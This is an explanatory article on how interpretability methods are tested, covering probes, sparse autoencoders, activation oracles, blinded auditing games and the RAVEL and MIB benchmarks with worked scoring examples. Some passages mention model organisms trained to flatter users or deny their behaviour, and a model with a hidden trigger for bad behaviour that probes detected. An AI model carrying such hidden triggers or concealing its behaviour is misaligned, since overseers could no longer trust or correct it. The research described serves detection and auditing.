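# Benchmarks and blinded auditing games for judging whether interpretability methods work

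## What would show that an interpretability method works?

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network represents and which internal steps produce its output. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

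A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can pass every behavioural test and still misbehave in a situation that its testers never tried. An interpretability method that showed what the model was computing might catch this safety problem earlier. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and they use two kinds of test to judge whether a method's account of a model is right. Benchmarks score a method on tasks with a measurable answer. In auditing games, investigators try to find a behaviour that someone else has hidden in a model.

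### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so information accumulates across layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

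The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last matrix to activations from earlier layers. For example, multiplying an activation from layer 6 of a twelve-layer model by the matrix gives a list of the tokens that already score highest at that layer. But middle layers may store information in a different format from the final layer, which would make the list unreliable.

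A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from labelled texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, and fits a formula that predicts the label. A probe is usually linear, meaning it is a direction in the space of activations, and its score depends on how far an activation extends along that direction.

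Researchers use probes and the logit lens only to observe a model's activations. In an intervention, they change the activations to see whether the output changes too. They can ablate a component (remove its contribution) or patch it (copy its activation from a run on one input into a run on another). They can also steer the model by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. A common choice of v is the average activation on examples of a wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of an unwanted one.

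With a probe, the researcher decides beforehand which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. Individual neurons make awkward units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore suppose that a model represents concepts as directions, and that any one activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation x, its encoder computes

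z = σ(Ex + b)

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Dz + c.

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. The entries of z are the SAE's latents. An SAE typically has several times more latents than x has entries, but almost all of them are zero for any one token. Each column of D is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active, plus a constant vector. In the classic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. Training doesn't label the directions. To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

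The most recent of these tools, the activation oracle, gives its answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it in *Activation Oracles* (2025). It is a language model trained to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations, usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its input is an activation and the text of a question. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes an activation from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a model's layers and asks the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The paper tries the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

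### Why an explanation can convince and still be wrong

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that the "true features" of a language model, meaning the concepts as the model itself represents them, are unknown. Researchers therefore cannot count how many of an SAE's latents match them. The causes of a model's answers are also unknown. A latent with a neat label, a probe with high accuracy and a fluent reply from an oracle may each describe something that the model never uses or that isn't in the model at all.

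*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 film-review sentences could still predict, with some success, whether each review was positive. The paper also collects similar earlier reports, including some in which SAEs yielded apparently interpretable latents from random networks. Some causal methods have produced explanations for random networks too.

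Another problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour in a trained network. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of the networks' learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both fell short. The analyses were rigorous, and the networks were far simpler than a commercial language model.

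An invented case shows how the mistake arises with a probe. Suppose that a school uses a language model to mark short essays as pass or fail, and a researcher worries that the model penalises pupils who learned English late. She trains a probe on the model's activations, and it tells late learners from native speakers with 96% accuracy. It would be natural to conclude that the model marks pupils by their background. To check, she removes the property. If w is the probe's direction and h an activation, she subtracts the part of h that lies along w,

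h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from h′. She repeats the step with fresh probes until none of them does better than guessing. The model then gives all 1,000 essays the same marks as before. The pupils' background was there to read in the activations, but the experiment gives no sign that the marks depended on it.

Researchers call this procedure amnesic probing. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still use the property, because it may carry a second copy of the information by another route. A changed answer is also inconclusive if the removal damaged something else.

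Real experiments have found the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. Ravichander and colleagues showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that a network could encode a property even when that property was random noise irrelevant to its task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from certain parts of the final layer, where patching had no effect on the answer, but recovered little of it from middle layers, where patching flipped the answer.

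*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the school example. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to respond incorrectly to factual statements, and examined a published probe for truth. They used an SAE to split the activations into latents, then ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. Only 12 latents appeared in the top hundred of both lists. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the latents on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap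 shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The result also covers only one probe in one model.

Probes can still be useful as alarms, because an alarm only requires that the information is present. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used linear probes on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The probes separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). To support a claim about why the model behaves as it does, researchers also need to intervene on the model.

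### Four substitutes for an answer key

Ground truth is an answer that researchers know independently of the method under test. Researchers have no such answer for the internal workings of real language models, so they have had to find substitutes.

Researchers can choose concepts that people can label, then use interventions to test whether a method has located them in a model. If a method has correctly identified where a model represents the country a city belongs to, changing that part should change the model's answers about the country but not its other answers about the city. RAVEL, a benchmark built on facts about named entities, works this way. The approach assumes that the model's concepts match the labels. If the model stores two of the labelled facts together, a method can score lower for describing it correctly.

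Researchers can also test a method without labelled concepts, by comparing part of the network with the whole model. They pick out a small part, called a circuit, switch off the rest, and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. This measure is called faithfulness, and the benchmark MIB uses it to compare methods for finding circuits. Researchers who rely on it assume that a circuit that matches the full model's outputs on the test inputs also produces them in the same way. But networks often contain several pathways that could each produce those outputs alone, so quite different circuits can pass the test.

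With synthetic data, researchers know exactly which features an SAE should recover. They generate thousands of random directions, add a few together at a time to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these activations and compare the directions it recovers with the originals. Chanin uses 16,384 known features to check the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Results from synthetic data are evidence about language models only if the models' activations are built in much the same way.

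The last substitute is a planted behaviour. Researchers deliberately train a model to behave in a specific way, such as flattering its users, then test whether a method can reveal the behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. In *Pando* (2026), the planted behaviour follows a known decision tree, so the researchers can work out the correct prediction for any new input. Auditing games also use planted behaviours, on the assumption that these leave the same sort of traces as behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A short burst of special training might leave unusually obvious traces, while training a model to deny its behaviour might make the behaviour unusually hard to find.

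Labelled concepts and whole-model agreement let researchers study an ordinary model, but provide only some of the correct answers to check a method against. Researchers know many more of the answers when they use synthetic data or planted behaviours, but they are then studying something they made for the test.

### Baselines, uplift and blinding

A score means little without a baseline, which is the result that a simpler or deliberately uninformative procedure gets on the same task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made an early case for baselines. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a classifier's decision. The paper compared each method's maps for a trained network with its maps for an untrained network of the same design. If the two sets look alike, the maps cannot be showing what the network learned.

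In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe a second time on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones would be left with only five points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a random network as a routine comparison for any method, but calls this a low bar. Comparing the method with a simpler one that already works is a harder test. An SAE could be compared to an ordinary probe, and an auditing tool to a plain conversation with the model.

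Uplift applies the same idea to the person or program using a tool: it is how much better an auditor does with the tool than without it. Barez and colleagues write one version as a difference of probabilities,

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If auditors identify the planted behaviour in 70% of models with a tool and in 65% without it, the tool's uplift is five percentage points. The control group matters especially for language models because an auditor restricted to black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can often draw out a secret by asking enough questions. *Pando* criticises earlier auditing set-ups for not limiting the questions, because this makes it difficult to tell what white-box tools, which use activations or weights, have added.

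Activation oracles need the comparison as much as any other tool. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Its answers might well be right, but an auditor could have given the same answers by reading the text.

Blinding means that whoever applies the method does not know the answer. A researcher who has trained a model to flatter and then looks for flattery among the 16,384 latents of an SAE will probably find a latent that is active on compliments, since an ordinary model is likely to represent compliments too. She will be inclined to stop there. A colleague who does not know about the flattery would have to pick that latent out from all the others, as would anyone examining a real model for faults that nobody has yet described. An automated auditor must also be blinded, because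 hints in its instructions would make the behaviour easier to find. A stricter design also hides whether there is anything to find, by mixing in models with no planted behaviour. Without these models, the test cannot measure how often a method raises a false alarm.

### The lack of agreed standards

Researchers have not agreed on which of these tests a method should have to pass. Barez and colleagues report that many methods have not been adequately compared with simple alternatives, and that researchers often choose examples on which the method does well. The measures also differ between methods. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far they shift the output, although people use all three to steer models.

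In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current mechanistic explanations don't meet these standards. In one of their examples, researchers used chat-formatted text to find an SAE latent for refusing requests, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five dimensions, from causal validity to whether people can use the explanation. They concede that other metrics would be equally defensible and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

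Researchers also disagree about what the tests should aim at. Some hope to recover the one true algorithm inside a network. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of this kind have an objective ground truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which is good to the extent that it helps people predict and control what the network does. If that view is right, a test of uplift loses little when the mechanism is unknown, as long as the network's behaviour is known.

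## Can a method change one fact in a model and leave the others alone?

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests a method by swapping facts between entities. If the method has found the part of an activation that holds a city's country, a researcher can replace that part in a run about Paris with the same part from a run about Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

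### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Entities of the same type have the same set of attributes. For example, each city has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude, while each verb has a definition, a past tense, a pronunciation and a third-person singular. The dataset has 23 attributes in total and contains 3,552 cities and between 563 and 986 entities of each of the other types.

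Some prompts ask for an attribute, either in an ordinary sentence or as an unfinished entry in JSON, a common data format. Others only mention an entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Before testing a model, researchers keep only the entities and prompts it handles well, because they would learn little from intervening on a fact the model doesn't know. For Llama2-7B, an open Meta model with 32 layers, Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities. The model answered 94 to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type.

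The benchmark tests each method on entities that were absent from the method's training data and on familiar entities in new prompts. The two results can differ a great deal. A linear probe read the birth years of Nobel laureates almost perfectly from new prompts about familiar people, but got only 1% right for new people. It had probably memorised each person's birth year.

### Copying a feature from one run into another

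The researchers run the model on a base prompt about Paris and on a source prompt about Tokyo. From the same layer of each run, they take the activation at the last token of the city's name. Call the Paris activation h and the Tokyo activation s. A method proposes a feature for "country", usually a set of directions, and the researchers compute

h′ = h + WᵀW(s − h),

where the rows of W are the proposed directions, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The formula swaps the part of h that lies along those directions for the matching part of s, and keeps the rest of h. The model then carries on from h′. In a toy activation with three entries, h might be (3, 1, 2) and s might be (7, 5, 4). If the first entry were the country feature, h′ would be (7, 1, 2).

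Researchers call this form of patching an interchange intervention. Its advantage over setting a feature to zero or adding noise is that the model actually produces the new value for some input.

Two scores follow from it. For a target attribute A,

Cause(A) = P(answer about A = the source entity's value),

Iso(A) = average over every other attribute B of P(answer about B = the base entity's value).

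"Iso" is short for isolation. The combined score is the mean of the two:

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)].

The table below is an invented illustration, in which a method copies Tokyo's "country" feature into a run about Paris.

| Question about Paris | Before | After | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe |
| Language | French | French | French |
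| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |
| Latitude | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The country changed as intended, so Cause is 1. Four of the other five answers did not change, so Iso is 0.8 and Disentangle is 0.9. The real scores are averages over thousands of such pairs.

A correct method can lose points on the continent row, because a model that worked out the continent from the country would answer "Asia" once the method had changed Paris's country to Japan. Huang and colleagues concede that a perfect score may be impossible, and nobody knows the highest score possible for a given model.

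A score around 50% is hardly better than what an intervention that changed nothing would get. Such an intervention would have a Cause near zero and an Iso close to the model's ordinary accuracy of about 95%, which averages to roughly 48%.

### The methods and their scores in 2024

Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the comparison had 16,384 latents. Neither method uses labels to learn its directions, so the researchers then fitted a classifier to predict the attribute and kept the directions with enough weight in it. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) does use labels, to search for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute, but its training doesn't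 use the model's answers.

The last two families of methods train on those answers. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which of the 4,096 entries to copy from the source run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns what to copy, but it can use any direction, so the feature may be spread across all the entries.

DAS starts with a set of random perpendicular directions; the researchers tried between 32 and 2,048. It performs the interchange intervention on a training pair, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks how probable the model now makes the answer "Japan". It then adjusts the directions to make that answer more probable, and repeats this over many pairs while the model's own weights stay fixed. In symbols, it minimises the average of

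L_cause = −log P(source value of A | prompt about A, run from h′).

Nothing in this loss discourages the directions from carrying Tokyo's language along with its country. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a second term:

L = L_cause + average over B ≠ A of −log P(base value of B | prompt about B, run from h′).

The extra term penalises the directions whenever the swap disturbs another attribute. Adding the same term to DBM gives MDBM. The table gives the Disentangle scores as percentages, averaged over the five entity types.

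| Method | Training signal for the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | None, then labels to select | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None, then labels to select | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Answers after the swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Answers after the swap, all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Answers after the swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
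| MDAS | Answers after the swap, all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Only the methods trained on the model's answers clearly beat doing nothing, though DBM's margin is small. The SAE often failed by changing too little. For the language of new cities, swapping its latents left the other attributes alone 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5% of the time. PCA failed by copying nearly everything, including attributes that should have stayed the same.

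The separate scores also show the effect of the second term in MDAS. For the country of new cities, DAS changed the answer in 83.8% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 30.1%. MDAS changed the country less often, in 65.6% of cases, but preserved the other attributes in 82.7%. On new verbs, MDAS changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases and scored below plain DAS overall. A verb's past tense and its third-person singular both depend on its spelling, so it may be impossible to swap one and keep the other.

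Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Since the methods optimise different objectives, this shared difficulty suggests that Llama2-7B itself stores those facts together. Separation improved with depth for the country feature that MDAS found, with Iso rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

### Later results on the same data

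In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of which token to intervene on, which MDAS leaves to the researcher. HyperDAS is a second neural network that takes as input a description, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations, then selects both the tokens and the directions. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS networks trained separately for each of five entity types reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. A single HyperDAS for all five types scored 80.7%.

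A network this flexible can also get a high score without locating anything. It could learn to check which attribute the prompt asks for, intervene if that is the target, and otherwise leave the activation alone. Sun and colleagues hid the relevant part of the prompt from HyperDAS to block this shortcut. They also argue that if a concept sits in one place, a method should read it from and write it to the same place. The best-scoring version usually reads from the last token of the source name but writes to the second-last token of the base name. When training encouraged symmetry, the average score fell to 76.9%, almost level with MDAS, although the symmetric version still did much better than MDAS on cities and worse on verbs. Much of the improvement over MDAS may therefore come from changing the answer more effectively rather than from locating the fact better.

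Two other projects used only the country, continent and language of cities. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included these attributes in a broader benchmark and again found that DAS did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when MIB's organisers opened it to outside teams, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of swaps that gave the expected answer, at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. These figures are therefore not comparable with Disentangle scores.

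| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| SAE latents, chosen by a trained mask | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Raw entries, chosen by a trained mask | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Arad and colleagues warn that the last row needs more controls, because a flexible enough method can itself learn the concept instead of finding it in the model.

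### What a high score establishes

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map from activations to features can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments on two tasks, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it held on test data that wasn't used to fit the map. Good results on held-out examples therefore don't rule out an invented feature.

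Ordinary DAS has a partial defence because it can only pick directions in the existing activation, not bend or recombine them, but this defence holds only if the model stores concepts along directions. A RAVEL result would be convincing if the method was simple and linear, succeeded on the trained model, and failed on a randomly initialised copy.

A method that passes such controls provides evidence of causal control, which a probe cannot provide. The result shows that a researcher can predictably change the model's answer about a chosen attribute, for entities that played no part in training, with limited damage to other answers.

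A researcher using DAS has to choose the attribute first. To train it on "country", she needs a list of cities, the country of each, and the answer the model should give after every swap. An auditor who suspected that a model favoured applicants from certain countries could assemble such data and test the suspicion. DAS would not help an auditor who had not thought of countries, because it cannot propose concepts. RAVEL does not reward methods that can. If an SAE had a latent for a property of cities that nobody had listed, such as whether they have a harbour, the latent would earn no points.

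### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can object that RAVEL favours methods trained for its test. MDAS trains on a smooth version of the score that the benchmark reports, while an SAE trains only to reconstruct activations from a few latents. The SAE in the 2024 comparison was also small, with four latents for every entry in the activation, and the researchers trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. They then used a classifier to select the latents that best predicted the attribute, but a latent can predict an attribute without affecting the model's answer. An SAE also reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so the swap introduces reconstruction error into the model, whereas the other methods can undo their transformations almost exactly.

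The argument for the comparison is that some people want to control a known concept and need to know which tool works best. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also did poorly when they were given more help. Mueller and colleagues took large public SAEs and chose which latents to swap with a mask, trained on the correct answers after a swap. They trained the same kind of mask on the raw entries of the activation. The raw entries did better on all three attributes (continent, language and country) in Llama-3.1, although SAE latents should have done better if they were closer to the model's own concepts. In the smaller Gemma-2, the two were within a point of each other on continent and language, and the raw entries led by nine points on country.

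More training data doesn't seem to raise SAEs' scores. *SAEBench* (2025) has its own version of RAVEL, which also uses a trained mask to pick latents. On that version, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.657 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.641 for one trained on 500 million. But scores vary with SAE design. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs.

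Those numbers are much better than the 48.6% of 2024, but the improvement may come from the mask. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which they froze part of the network at random values or kept it close to them. In one variant, every latent's direction was fixed at random values. On this RAVEL test, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. With 73,728 latents available, a mask trained on the right answers can probably combine directions that mean nothing individually into a usable "country" feature.

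So the supervision makes the comparison more even, but it makes the result harder to credit to the SAE. It also means the comparison doesn't test the SAE's main attraction, which is that it needs no list of concepts.

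## Can a method find the parts of a model that do a task?

RAVEL tests whether a method can find one fact in one activation. Most of what a language model does takes many components working together, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether methods can find those components. In the first of its two tracks, circuit localisation, a method has to pick out the components and connections that produce the model's answers on a task. In the second, causal variable localisation, it has to find where the model keeps an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

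### The tasks and models

Both tracks use four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name "Mary". In the arithmetic task, it adds and subtracts numbers with up to two digits. Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) uses easy questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses school science questions, also with four options, divided into an easy set and a harder set. The variable track adds the RAVEL questions about cities.

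Four of the five models are ordinary language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth, from a collection called InterpBench, is a small model that researchers trained to use a circuit they had chosen, so its circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues tested an ordinary model on a task only if it got at least 75% of the answers right.

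Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, a similar prompt with a different right answer. For the sentence about the apple, the partner might have Mary give it away, which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers can try their methods on a public test set, and the leaderboard scores entries on a private one. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

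### Ranking the connections

Researchers define a circuit as a subset of the nodes and edges in a graph of the model. The nodes are mostly attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activation at a single token. An edge carries information from one node's output to a later node's input.

Edge activation patching is the direct way to rank the edges. The researcher replaces one edge's value at a time with its value from the counterfactual prompt and measures how much the model's answer changes. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for large models.

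Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If node i outputs a on the original prompt and ã on the counterfactual, and h is the input to node j, the score of the edge from i to j is

(a − ã) · ∂z/∂h,

where z is the model's output. The first factor is how much the message along the edge would change, and the second is how sensitive the output is to a small change at the receiving end. The estimate treats that sensitivity as constant, which goes wrong when the output responds in a curve. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the sensitivity over several steps between the two prompts, mixing either their input embeddings or their activations.

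Mask optimisation gives each edge an adjustable weight between "keep" and "replace". Training adjusts all the weights together to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) was the mask-optimisation method in MIB's first comparison.

All these methods give each edge a score. The evaluators keep the top-scoring 0.1% of edges, then the top 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 50%, each time setting the remaining edges to their counterfactual values.

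### The faithfulness curve

Let m be the model's score for the right answer to the original prompt minus its score for the right answer to the counterfactual. In the apple sentence, m is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is an empty circuit, with every component set to its counterfactual value. Suppose that the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, and that the empty circuit prefers "John" by 4, so m(∅) is −4. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 points has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

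A circuit that gives "Mary" a 6-point lead has a faithfulness of 1.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a model usually contains components that reduce the right answer's lead, and a circuit that leaves them out can produce a larger lead than the full model.

A single circuit size would make a poor test, because the cut-off is arbitrary and one ranking may do well at 1% of the edges while another does well at 10%. MIB therefore plots f against the share k of edges kept and takes two areas:

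CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

both from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect match at 1, and lower is better. The table shows faithfulness for two invented methods.

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
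|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines, and multiplying the width of each stretch by its average height, gives method A a CPR of

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93.

The same sum for method B gives 1.13. But A's curve differs from 1 only at the start, so its CMD is 0.07, while B's is 0.35. Method B scores better on CPR because it found the components that help the right answer and left out those that hurt it, while A scores better on CMD because it reproduces the model as it is. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

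Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Slaying the Hydra* that both areas, CPR and CMD, give too little weight to small circuits. Going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They show two curves for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and overshoots. CPR and CMD both give the late one a better score, although the early one locates the behaviour in fewer parts. They propose measuring the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale.

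### Which methods lead on circuits

Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution and mask optimisation did better than other approaches. The table gives CPR on the public test set for some of their methods, as listed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives the average over eleven model-task pairs, and a dash marks methods missing any of the eleven results.

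| Method | Basis of the ranking | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes | Attention patterns | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| UGS | Trained mask | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 | – |
| Edge activation patching | One run per edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| EAP | Gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
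| EAP-IG, inputs | Averaged gradient | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |

A random ranking still scores about 0.25, the area under a curve that stays at zero until half the edges are included and then rises in a straight line to 1. UGS is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, which corresponds to a faithfulness of 1. Its training doesn't reward exceeding 1, which helps explain why it looks mediocre beside EAP-IG.

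Ranking edges does not always beat ranking whole nodes. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG over edges scored 1.85 and its counterpart over nodes scored 0.76. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, the node version scored higher, at 1.87 compared with 1.05 for edges.

Surprisingly, EAP-IG beats edge activation patching on both Qwen-2.5 tasks, even though EAP and EAP-IG use less compute and only estimate the effects that edge activation patching measures exactly. A likely reason is that components interact, so the exact effect of removing one edge is a poor predictor of the effect of removing thousands at once.

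Edin and colleagues give a small example from inside an attention head. Suppose the head divides its attention between three tokens in the proportions 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. If a researcher blocks either of the first two tokens, the head's attention moves to the other and the output is still 1. The output changes to 0 only if she blocks both, so both tokens look irrelevant when tested one at a time. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

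Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes how gradients flow backwards through the model to account for such interactions. It raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13, but its CMD was about the same as EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. Doing so improves CPR, but the CMD comparison uses only the absolute size of each edge's score. An average faithfulness of 2.13 is also far from the full model's 1, so these circuits show which parts favour the right answer more than how the model settles on it.

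### The 2025 shared task and later results

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran its 2025 shared task on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores of three versions of EAP. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as a good initial guess for a slower method, training a mask. Their hybrid ensemble averages the scores from the three EAP versions and the trained mask.

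Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to choose which edges to keep after scoring them. The same edge could get a positive score on some samples of a task and a negative one on others, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. They replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit.

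| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtering and optimised selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

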